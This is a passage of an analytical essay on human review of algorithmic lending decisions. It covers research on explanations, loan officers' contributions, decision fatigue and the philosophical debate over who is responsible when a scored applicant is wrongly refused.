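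The lender may not want to examine unfair refusals closely either. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that secrecy can hide a decision-maker's lapses and biases, and that society often bears the harm. A lender that loses little from unfair refusals has little reason to make its staff read about them.

### Showing every reviewer the reasons

One possible remedy is to remove the button and display the explanation on every file. This would make it harder for loan officers to claim ignorance, but the evidence that it would make decisions fairer is mixed.

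In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 Americans to predict whether microloan applicants would repay on time. The participants had help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Among the applicants participants saw first, it predicted timely repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university, which could be a women's college, so the model could disadvantage women without using gender directly.

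Participants in the explanation groups saw a chart of each input's influence without having to ask. The chart helped them notice the bias when it listed gender, but not when it listed university. In both cases, they accepted fewer women than participants without a chart did. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may have helped people rationalise the model's predictions instead of challenging them.

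Participants did better and accepted more women when they had the chart and also learned that the model failed a standard fairness test. The same disclosure without a chart did not significantly change decisions, perhaps because participants knew there was a problem but not which predictions it affected.

These results seem to conflict with the rise in overrides in Chan's experiment, perhaps because the tasks differed. Chan's participants decided who should receive a loan, while those in the microloan study predicted who would repay. Someone asked only for a forecast might treat gender as useful evidence.

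Other findings count against simply showing people more information. Explanations slowed down the fraud analysts described earlier and did not reduce their losses. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals could make worse decisions when AI recommendations came with explanations than when they came without. In a randomised experiment with loan specialists, Hoong found that a simplified AI signal led to better decisions than the full risk score.

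A lender that requires loan officers to open explanations should therefore include its own test findings in them, such as "this model gives low scores to applicants from women's colleges, and we have found no good reason for it". It can do this only if it has tested the model for bias. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to be able to interpret the output, but it does not require them to open an explanation.

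### What 24 officers added to a model

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied loan officers at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. The company let an AI model decide on loans alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought people back. It did so partly because a new 24% cap on interest limited what it could charge risky borrowers, and partly because it wanted to reach more small businesses, whose prospects are hard to judge from data alone.

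The model uses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons. The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

To measure an officer's contribution, Chen and colleagues compared the actual profit on each loan with an estimate of the profit on the model's terms, then divided the difference by the amount lent. In their example, the model recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The customer borrowed 100,000 yuan, and the company made 5,933 yuan. The researchers assumed that the customer would have borrowed half as much with half the limit, for a profit of 3,491 yuan:

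(5,933 − 3,491) ÷ 100,000 = 2.44%

The officer's terms earned 5.9% of the amount lent and the model's would have earned 7.0%, so the officer's terms earned more in total only because the officer lent more. The company benefits from this if it has money to spare, but it may not if it could have lent the extra 50,000 yuan to someone else.

Officers raised the average profit per loan from 12,109 to 13,153 yuan, but they reduced profit on about 43% of loans. They lent more than the model recommended, at lower rates and for longer. In 61% of cases they approved an applicant the model had recommended refusing. For these loans, the researchers assumed the company would otherwise have lent the money to other customers at the average rate. Small changes in such assumptions could easily alter the average gain.

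### Soft information, conflicts of interest and aversion

The study is more useful on when officers helped and when they did harm. The table shows how much each feature of a loan was associated with a higher or lower contribution, in percentage points of the amount lent. On 1 July 2024 the company changed how it judged officers, so Chen and colleagues also give figures for each half of the year.

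| Feature of the loan | Whole year | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Comment discusses business prospects | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Comment mentions family support | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
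| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer works in a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer lags behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requests documents the AI has processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approval came in a peak hour | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
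| Approval came around a public holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

The first five features represent soft information, facts that are hard to put into a database. For example, one officer noted that a rise in debt had paid for a home renovation that was now finished, while a model might have data only on the debt.

The next three factors represent conflicts of interest. Officers may be too generous to applicants from their home area. They may also rarely visit the remote colleagues who prepare applications, and those colleagues could misrepresent the applicants. The company also displayed everyone's approvals on a large screen, which put pressure on officers who had fallen behind. These results held up best when the researchers assumed that customers would have borrowed the same amount, up to the model's limit, while the results on soft information became much weaker.

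Chen and colleagues treat loans from other lenders and repeated requests for documents as signs of officers' aversion to algorithms. They reason that the model handles complicated debts better than people do, so officers should defer to it. Both measures are questionable. Having other loans is a characteristic of the borrower and doesn't show how the officer feels about algorithms. An officer who asks for a bank statement again may be checking for an error, as the reviewer did when he found the missing credit limit. The effect of document requests was no longer significant once the researchers included all the features together.

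### Judging officers by quantity and quality

Before July 2024, officers received a salary and a bonus, and the company focused mainly on how many loans they approved. The new policy gave equal weight to the number of loans and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months.

When officers' pay depended on the outcome, soft information about family support and business prospects became more valuable, and the harm associated with hometown ties and remote areas shrank. But lagging behind colleagues, both signs of aversion to the model, and working in peak hours did more harm than before. Officers who had to answer for defaults may have investigated more carefully and trusted the model less. The careful work may also have tired them more.

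The new policy may not have caused all of this. Every officer came under it at once, so there was no comparison group. At about the same time, the company separated its loan department from the department that recruits customers, which could have reduced the pressure to approve weak applications.

A default rate also doesn't show whether an officer was right to depart from a model. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes an experiment in which people who departed from AI advice received lower bonuses even when their own judgement led to a better result. An officer who expects a similar penalty has a good reason to agree with the model's score.

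### Tired officers and refused requests

The Chinese study measured fatigue only through its effect on profit, but an older study, *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021), shows how it can hurt customers. It examined 26,501 decisions by 30 officers at a large bank on requests to change the terms of existing loans. Officers decided an average of 46 requests a day and approved 40% of them. For a typical request, the estimated chance of approval was 3 to 4 percentage points lower between 11:00 and 14:00 than earlier in the morning.

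Baer and Schnall estimate that if officers had approved requests at their early-morning rate all day, the bank would have approved 569 more that month and collected about $509,000 more. In this case, better-rested staff would have benefited both the bank and its customers.

The time of day is an imperfect measure of fatigue, however, because different cases may arrive at different hours. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* examined how nurses rated the urgency of calls. The calls had reached more tired and less tired nurses roughly by chance, and the researchers found no sign that fatigue affected the ratings. Baer and Schnall controlled for the size and risk of each loan, but they could not see when officers took breaks. A bank could test the effect of fatigue properly by varying how many files its reviewers receive.

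### Profit and the applicant's interests

Both of the main studies tied pay to repayment. Officers in China made better use of soft information, while Chan's participants avoided explanations. These results are compatible because soft information, such as a fact about family support, helps an officer predict repayment and earn a bonus, whereas an explanation may contain evidence of discrimination, which gives the officer a reason to give up a profitable decision.

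Practices that help the lender can also be unfair to applicants. An officer who asks whether a borrower's son will help with repayments may make a safer loan, but this puts an equally capable borrower without willing relatives at a disadvantage. Referrals favour people with the right acquaintances. Leniency towards people from the officer's home province lowers the lender's profit and gives cheaper credit only to those borrowers.

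A larger loan does not always benefit the borrower. The Chinese company recovers most of its money partly because it can contact late payers' relatives and business associates, and because borrowers cannot declare personal bankruptcy. Profit measured after such collection does not show whether borrowers could afford the debt.

Moving back to automation would not necessarily serve applicants better. Spiegel (2026) reports in *How AI Adoption Might Affect Bank Lending* that banks that use AI more heavily tend to have higher returns and devote a smaller share of their lending to small businesses. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that applicants whose case depends on soft information are worse off when nobody collects it.

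The Chinese study has no data on refused applicants, because the company is not allowed to keep it. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not affect their comparison, since officers and the model generally agreed on these refusals. Their argument is reasonable for measuring profit, but applicants whom both wrongly refused still go without a loan.

The company's target for the number of loans gives officers a reason to approve people, including some who cannot repay, while its penalty for defaults gives them a reason to refuse anyone whose ability to repay is in doubt. Neither measure specifically rewards officers for correcting unfair refusals. To reward this, a lender could have someone else check a sample of each officer's refusals and count the findings in the officer's evaluation.

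## Whether an explanation makes the reviewer responsible

Pay, workload and screen design affect whether a reviewer reads an explanation. Suppose he does read it and still refuses the applicant who scored 580, although she would have scored 620 if the agency had recorded her credit limit. Some philosophers argue that the right explanation makes him responsible for such a refusal, while their critics fear that it will only make him look responsible.

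### The responsibility gap

The debate started with *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which describes a problem with machines that learn. Ordinarily, the operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as the manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. The manual lets the operator predict the machine's behaviour and so control it. This division breaks down when a machine changes its own rules during use. In one of Matthias's examples, an office lift that learns traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control over the machine to be fairly held responsible.

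Matthias rejects the remedy of having an expert check every output, in a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer. The system is meant for places that have no expert, he argues, and would be unnecessary if one were always available. This argument is not enough to rule out such checks in lending, where a model can decide most applications and leave the rest to people.

The gap is also narrower for a points-based scorecard than for the lift, because the scorecard does not change while the lender uses it and its developer can work out any score from the table of points. Newer models can be hard to predict even if they never change after training.

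### The argument from reason-giving

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a person in the loop can often close the gap, provided that he gets the right kind of explanation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a decision made with AI seriously wrongs someone, there should be a person whom others can fairly blame.
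2. Often the only suitable person is the one who makes the final decision in that case.
3. He is responsible only if he is in a position to know what he is doing, including what makes it wrong.
4. Often he is not in that position unless he knows the system's reasons for its recommendation.
5. If he knows those reasons and then decides, he can answer for the decision.

"Responsible" here means open to fair blame or praise, which differs from accountability in Bovens's sense of having to justify oneself to a forum.

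Baum and colleagues support the first premise with the example of Herbert, a human resources manager, and April, a Black applicant whom a hiring system ranks low because of her race and gender. If others can blame Herbert, he has a reason to be careful. April should also be able to demand an apology from someone, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, because people built and used the system that harmed her.

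The appeal to justice is weaker for our credit card applicant, because its premise fits discrimination better than clerical errors. Another bank failed to report a number, but nobody treated her with contempt. She probably wants the card and a corrected record more than she wants someone to resent, and the lender can give her the card without blaming anyone.

The second premise depends on there being a reason not to simply blame the people who built or bought the system. Baum and colleagues point out that there may be too many of them to single one out, and that even thorough testing may not reveal a particular bad output. The developers may also have built the best system possible, in which case they did nothing wrong even though it fails on rare occasions.

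These excuses seem weak in our applicant's case. The FDIC's manual described missing credit limits in 2007, so a developer or validator could have foreseen the problem and had the system refer such files to a reviewer. Baum and colleagues accept that people further up the chain may share responsibility. But a lender that investigated only the reviewer would overlook the people who could most easily have prevented the mistake.

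### What the reviewer is in a position to know

The third premise, known as the epistemic condition, is standard in philosophy. A person can be responsible for an action under one description but not under another. Someone who flips a light switch and, because of a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but without an explanation he may have no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her.

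The reviewer's refusal also has several descriptions, and his screen affects which of them he can know:

| What the screen shows | What he can know he is doing |
|---|---|
| "Score: 580" | Refusing someone whose score falls between the cutoffs |
| "Use of credit: 20 points out of 60" | Refusing someone whose record suggests heavy use of credit |
| "Use of credit: 20 points, no limit on record" | Refusing someone whose score may depend on a gap in the data |

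Only the last screen directly shows why the refusal is a mistake. The second gives an accurate feature attribution, but that alone makes the reviewer hardly more to blame for the mistake than the bare score does. A reviewer who knew from his training that limits are sometimes missing might become suspicious. Baum and colleagues make a similar point about Herbert, who may need background knowledge to recognise that a college or postcode stands in for race. If he lacks that knowledge, whoever should have prepared him for the job may be to blame.

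The condition also covers what a person could easily have found out. A reviewer who deliberately leaves an explanation unopened therefore can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know.

Baum and colleagues defend the fourth premise with a case of disagreement. Suppose the reviewer has already read our applicant's file and would approve her because she has a steady job and has never paid late, but the model's recommendation is to refuse. His reasons are good but not conclusive. The model may have made a mistake or picked up a pattern that he missed. Without an explanation he cannot tell which, so either choice would be arbitrary. They argue that there is no point in combining a reviewer with a model if the recommendation helps him only when it matches his own view.

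This goes too far. Agreement between two imperfect judges can be useful evidence if they don't always make the same mistakes. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record may sometimes settle which judge to trust. A reviewer can also investigate for himself, as ours did when he asked for the bank statement. An explanation would have shown him where to look, but he found the error without one.

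### The model's reasons and the reviewer's own

As with American refusal notices, the true reason for a decision need not be a good one. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, the considerations on which someone acts, from normative reasons, the facts that count for or against the action. Someone may eat spinach because they believe it is a good source of iron. That is their motivating reason, but Baum and colleagues point out that the belief is false, so it is not a normative reason.

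The model's motivating reason for a low score is "She uses nearly all her available credit", which is also false. Baum and colleagues want explanations to give motivating reasons because systems make mistakes that a reviewer needs to see. The reviewer must then judge whether the reasons are good. If he refuses the card and can only repeat the model's reasons, he has explained the score but hasn't justified his decision.

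Baum and colleagues use "reasons" for information that plays a certain role in producing a model's output, whether or not anything is aware of it. This usage may seem misplaced because a model has no beliefs. *The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Baum, Schlüter and colleagues, defends it with an argument that starts from how well such systems work for us.

Knowing the model's reasons helps the reviewer resolve two kinds of disagreement. One is about facts. If the model treats the applicant as using nearly all her credit and she says she uses a third, a bank statement can settle it. The other is about what the facts imply. The model may be correct that she moved four months ago, but the reviewer may know that she moved because she had bought a flat. No document can settle what the move implies, but he could reasonably conclude that the short residence is no sign of instability in her case.

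A good explanation would therefore show what role each fact played as well as how much weight it had. An ordinary feature attribution shows the weight but not whether one fact cancelled another, and a counterfactual can also leave the role unclear. Baum and colleagues regard LIME as a starting point and admit that much technical work remains. If a method gets the model's reasons wrong, the reviewer may understand what he is doing no better than he would without it.

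The fifth premise depends on more than knowledge. Herbert is a competent manager who is free to decide. Suppose our reviewer sees "no limit on record" but has four minutes per file and no permission to contact applicants. He may be to blame if he never reports the problem, but hardly for a refusal he had no real way to avoid under his procedures. If he had an hour, could ask for a bank statement and refused the applicant anyway, blaming him would be fair. An explanation can complete the case for holding a reviewer responsible, but it can't make up for a lack of time or authority.

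### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation but harms that person. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a tank that misleadingly stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored a recurring fault and had staff take shortcuts when testing valves.

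Elish also examines the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Research shows that people handle such sudden handovers badly, but the certificate covers only the software, not the combination of software and pilot. If the combination fails, only the pilot appears to be at fault. A bank leaves the same gap if it validates its scorecard without testing how reviewers use it.

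Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and its manufacturer got the blame. Elish notes that the public heard about the accidents only after months of investigation, and that the technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain.

This contrast suggests that an explanation could increase the blame a reviewer receives by more than it increases the blame he deserves. A reviewer who sees only "580" resembles the Therac-25 technicians, and few people would blame him for missing an error. If his screen also lists ten attributions, one of them odd, he looks like someone who should have noticed, even if he had only four minutes. Elish does not test this, and her cases are famous accidents, whereas a wrongly refused credit card rarely makes the news. But a manager could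 easily answer a complaint by pointing out that the odd attribution was on the reviewer's screen.

Baum and colleagues have a good reply in principle. Their argument is about when blame is fair, and the epistemic condition gives an unfairly blamed reviewer a defence. In practice, he needs someone to listen to that defence, and the managers who investigate a mistake may be the same people who set his workload.

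### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found two flaws. The first is that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. Governments expect staff to correct algorithms that they adopted because the algorithms predict better than those staff do. People are bad at recognising when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations can lead them to trust mistaken advice.

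The second flaw is that oversight makes a faulty system seem safe and shifts responsibility from those who chose it to frontline staff. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the technology was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible than the investigators because they had put such a system into use.

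Courts can make the same mistake. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless unless it sometimes changes a sentence, and if it does, it has to be good enough to do so. A lender is in a similar position if it praises its model's accuracy to investors but tells a customer who complains that the score is "only one factor".

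The first flaw is less general than it looked in 2021. In the microloan experiments, evaluators with rich information and explanations could improve on an algorithm's decisions. Explanations did not help the fraud analysts, however, so each lender has to find out whether its own reviewers improve its decisions.

Better reviewers would not remove the second flaw. Green argues that even ideal oversight can make an unjust system look legitimate. This is a bigger problem for police facial recognition, which many people want to ban, than for credit scoring, since few people object to lenders estimating whether a borrower will repay. But the problem does apply to particular inputs to a credit score. An underwriter at Earnest could have corrected every factual error in an applicant's file and still left the applicant with fewer points because of their school's default rate.

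Baum and colleagues add that a reviewer who sees many recommendations is well placed to notice a pattern of bias and show that the developers are at fault. This could return responsibility to the developers, provided that someone with authority acts on the reviewer's reports. Green doesn't want to abolish oversight or excuse reviewers completely either. He thinks their share of the blame should depend on whether the organisation should have used the system at all and whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to oversee it.

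### Blame that moves to the applicant

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) focuses more on the algorithm and the person it assesses than on the reviewer. An algorithm that gives reasons can look like an agent, and people blame agents who act on bad reasons. A person who learns what would have changed the decision about them can seem to have had control over it. Designers could exploit both impressions to escape blame.

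For example, our applicant could read "use of credit" in her refusal notice and conclude that she borrowed too much. The notice doesn't mention the bank that failed to report her limit or the developer who let the scorecard use her highest past balance instead. Lima and colleagues describe an applicant who learns that she has too little collateral, which may be true but gives her no real control over the decision.

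Their evidence for the shift is mostly indirect. They cite studies in which people blamed AI systems for harm, sometimes about as much as they blamed humans, and others in which an agent's reasons affected how much people blamed it. They cite no experiment showing that an explanation shifts blame from a designer to an applicant. The possibility still deserves attention because Dolan describes research suggesting that explanations can soften blame.

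The lender could meet part of the objection with better wording, such as "Your other bank has not reported your credit limit, so our scorecard used your highest past balance." This attributes each action to the organisation that took it. Lima and colleagues also recommend models that people can read directly, because these draw attention to the developers' choices. They want developers to test explanations on the people who will receive them. None of this helps if the lender does not know about the gap in its data.

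### Meaningful human control

Responsibility need not rest with either the reviewer or the system's designers alone, though these arguments tend to set one against the other. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a way to divide it. Meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, requires more than having a human in the loop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

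The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good results until it was tested on a husky in the snow. We can test for tracking by asking what would have happened if the facts had been different. If our applicant's true limit had been ten times higher, the agency would still have had no limit on record and she would still have scored 580, so in her case the scorecard was not tracking how much of her credit she used.

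The tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to several people. A pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will allow him to do his duty, but he has to rely on engineers and inspectors. If they failed and he could not have known, the responsibility traces back to them.

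They also discuss a thought experiment in which a captain makes a man called Jim choose one prisoner to be shot, and will shoot them all if Jim refuses. The captain is responsible for the death because he created the choice. A manager who allows four minutes per file has done far less wrong, but she too has limited what the reviewer can do.

For our applicant, the responsibility could be divided like this:

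- The developer answers for using the highest past balance in place of a missing limit, if he knew or should have known that it would lower people's scores.
- The manager answers for the cutoffs, the time per file and the reviewer's authority to ask for documents.
- The reviewer answers for what he could see and had a real chance to act on.

The reviewer's and the manager's shares of responsibility do not have to add up to a fixed total. If the reviewer ignored a clear warning that he had time to check, each of them is still responsible for their own failings.

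Tracing also covers automatic refusals. No reviewer sees the application of someone who scores 540, so responsibility is traced directly to the people who designed and approved the process. Baum and colleagues are more doubtful that anyone can be responsible for a fully automated decision, so they usually want a person in the loop. They consider the two accounts compatible, because giving that person the system's reasons may be one way to achieve meaningful human control.

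The account leaves two problems for lenders. An organisation could use the phrase "at least one person" to name a scapegoat, unless it also shows what that person knew and could do. The tracking condition also does not settle whose reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, so a scorecard that accurately applied a lender's unfair policy might satisfy the condition.

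### Five repairs and their costs

Suppose the lender refers 300 applications a month to reviewers and refuses 1,000 in total, and an hour of staff time costs €50. With some made-up but plausible workloads, five possible repairs compare as follows:

| Repair | Work involved | Staff cost | Objection it mainly meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of oversight before launch | 20 reviewers judge 100 old files each, at 15 minutes a file | €25,000 once | Green: nobody has shown that oversight works |
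| Override log | 2 minutes for each of 300 referrals | €500 a month | Elish: the reviewer takes the blame for others' choices |
| Audit of reviewers | A colleague decides 50 files again, at 30 minutes a file | €1,250 a month | Green: reviewers may do harm unnoticed |
| Named system owner | A manager spends 20 hours a month on the role | €1,000 a month | Green: responsibility moves down to frontline staff |
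| Independent body for disputed refusals | 20 complaints, at 5 hours each | €5,000 a month | Lima and colleagues: applicants have only a sense of control |

The test before launch follows Green's proposal. He would start with laypeople in a laboratory because they are quick to recruit, then test the staff who will use the system, and keep monitoring them after launch. Testing the person and the software together would also fill the gap that Elish found in autopilot certification. Green adds a second stage, in which the public or an elected body approves the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology. A private lender has no electorate, but a supervisor could read the test results. The larger drawback may be delay, which also hurts applicants if the new model is better than the old one.

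An override log protects the reviewer only if it also records the cases where he agreed with the system and the conditions he worked under, such as what his screen showed, how long he had and which documents he could request. If 15 entries in a month mention a missing limit, the manager can hardly claim that she wasn't told. But the log could also count against a reviewer by proving that a warning was on his screen. Lima and colleagues favour a wider record, called reviewability, that starts with the decision to commission a system and includes its designers' choices. This costs more, but an investigator could then examine everyone's part in the decision.

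Auditing only the reviewers would make the crumple zone worse, because every error the audit found would be attributed to them. The auditor should therefore also record whether the first reviewer had the facts and the time to decide correctly.

Having a named owner partly answers Matthias, and British rules on senior managers already come close to requiring one. Lima and colleagues cite Champagne and Tonkens, who proposed in the debate about military robots that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance. Such a person would not have to predict each output. Baum and colleagues could fairly object that accepting responsibility does not make her blameworthy for a mistake nobody could foresee, but she could still owe the applicant an apology and a remedy. If she cannot take the scorecard out of use, however, the lender has only made someone more senior the crumple zone.

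The independent body is the most expensive of the monthly repairs and the only one that gives the applicant any power of her own. It would need access to the model and the authority to make the lender decide again. Green warns that a right to review after a decision puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use that right. The lender could reduce that burden by sending the body a random sample of refusals each month, including automatic ones, so that some applicants would have their cases reviewed without having to ask.
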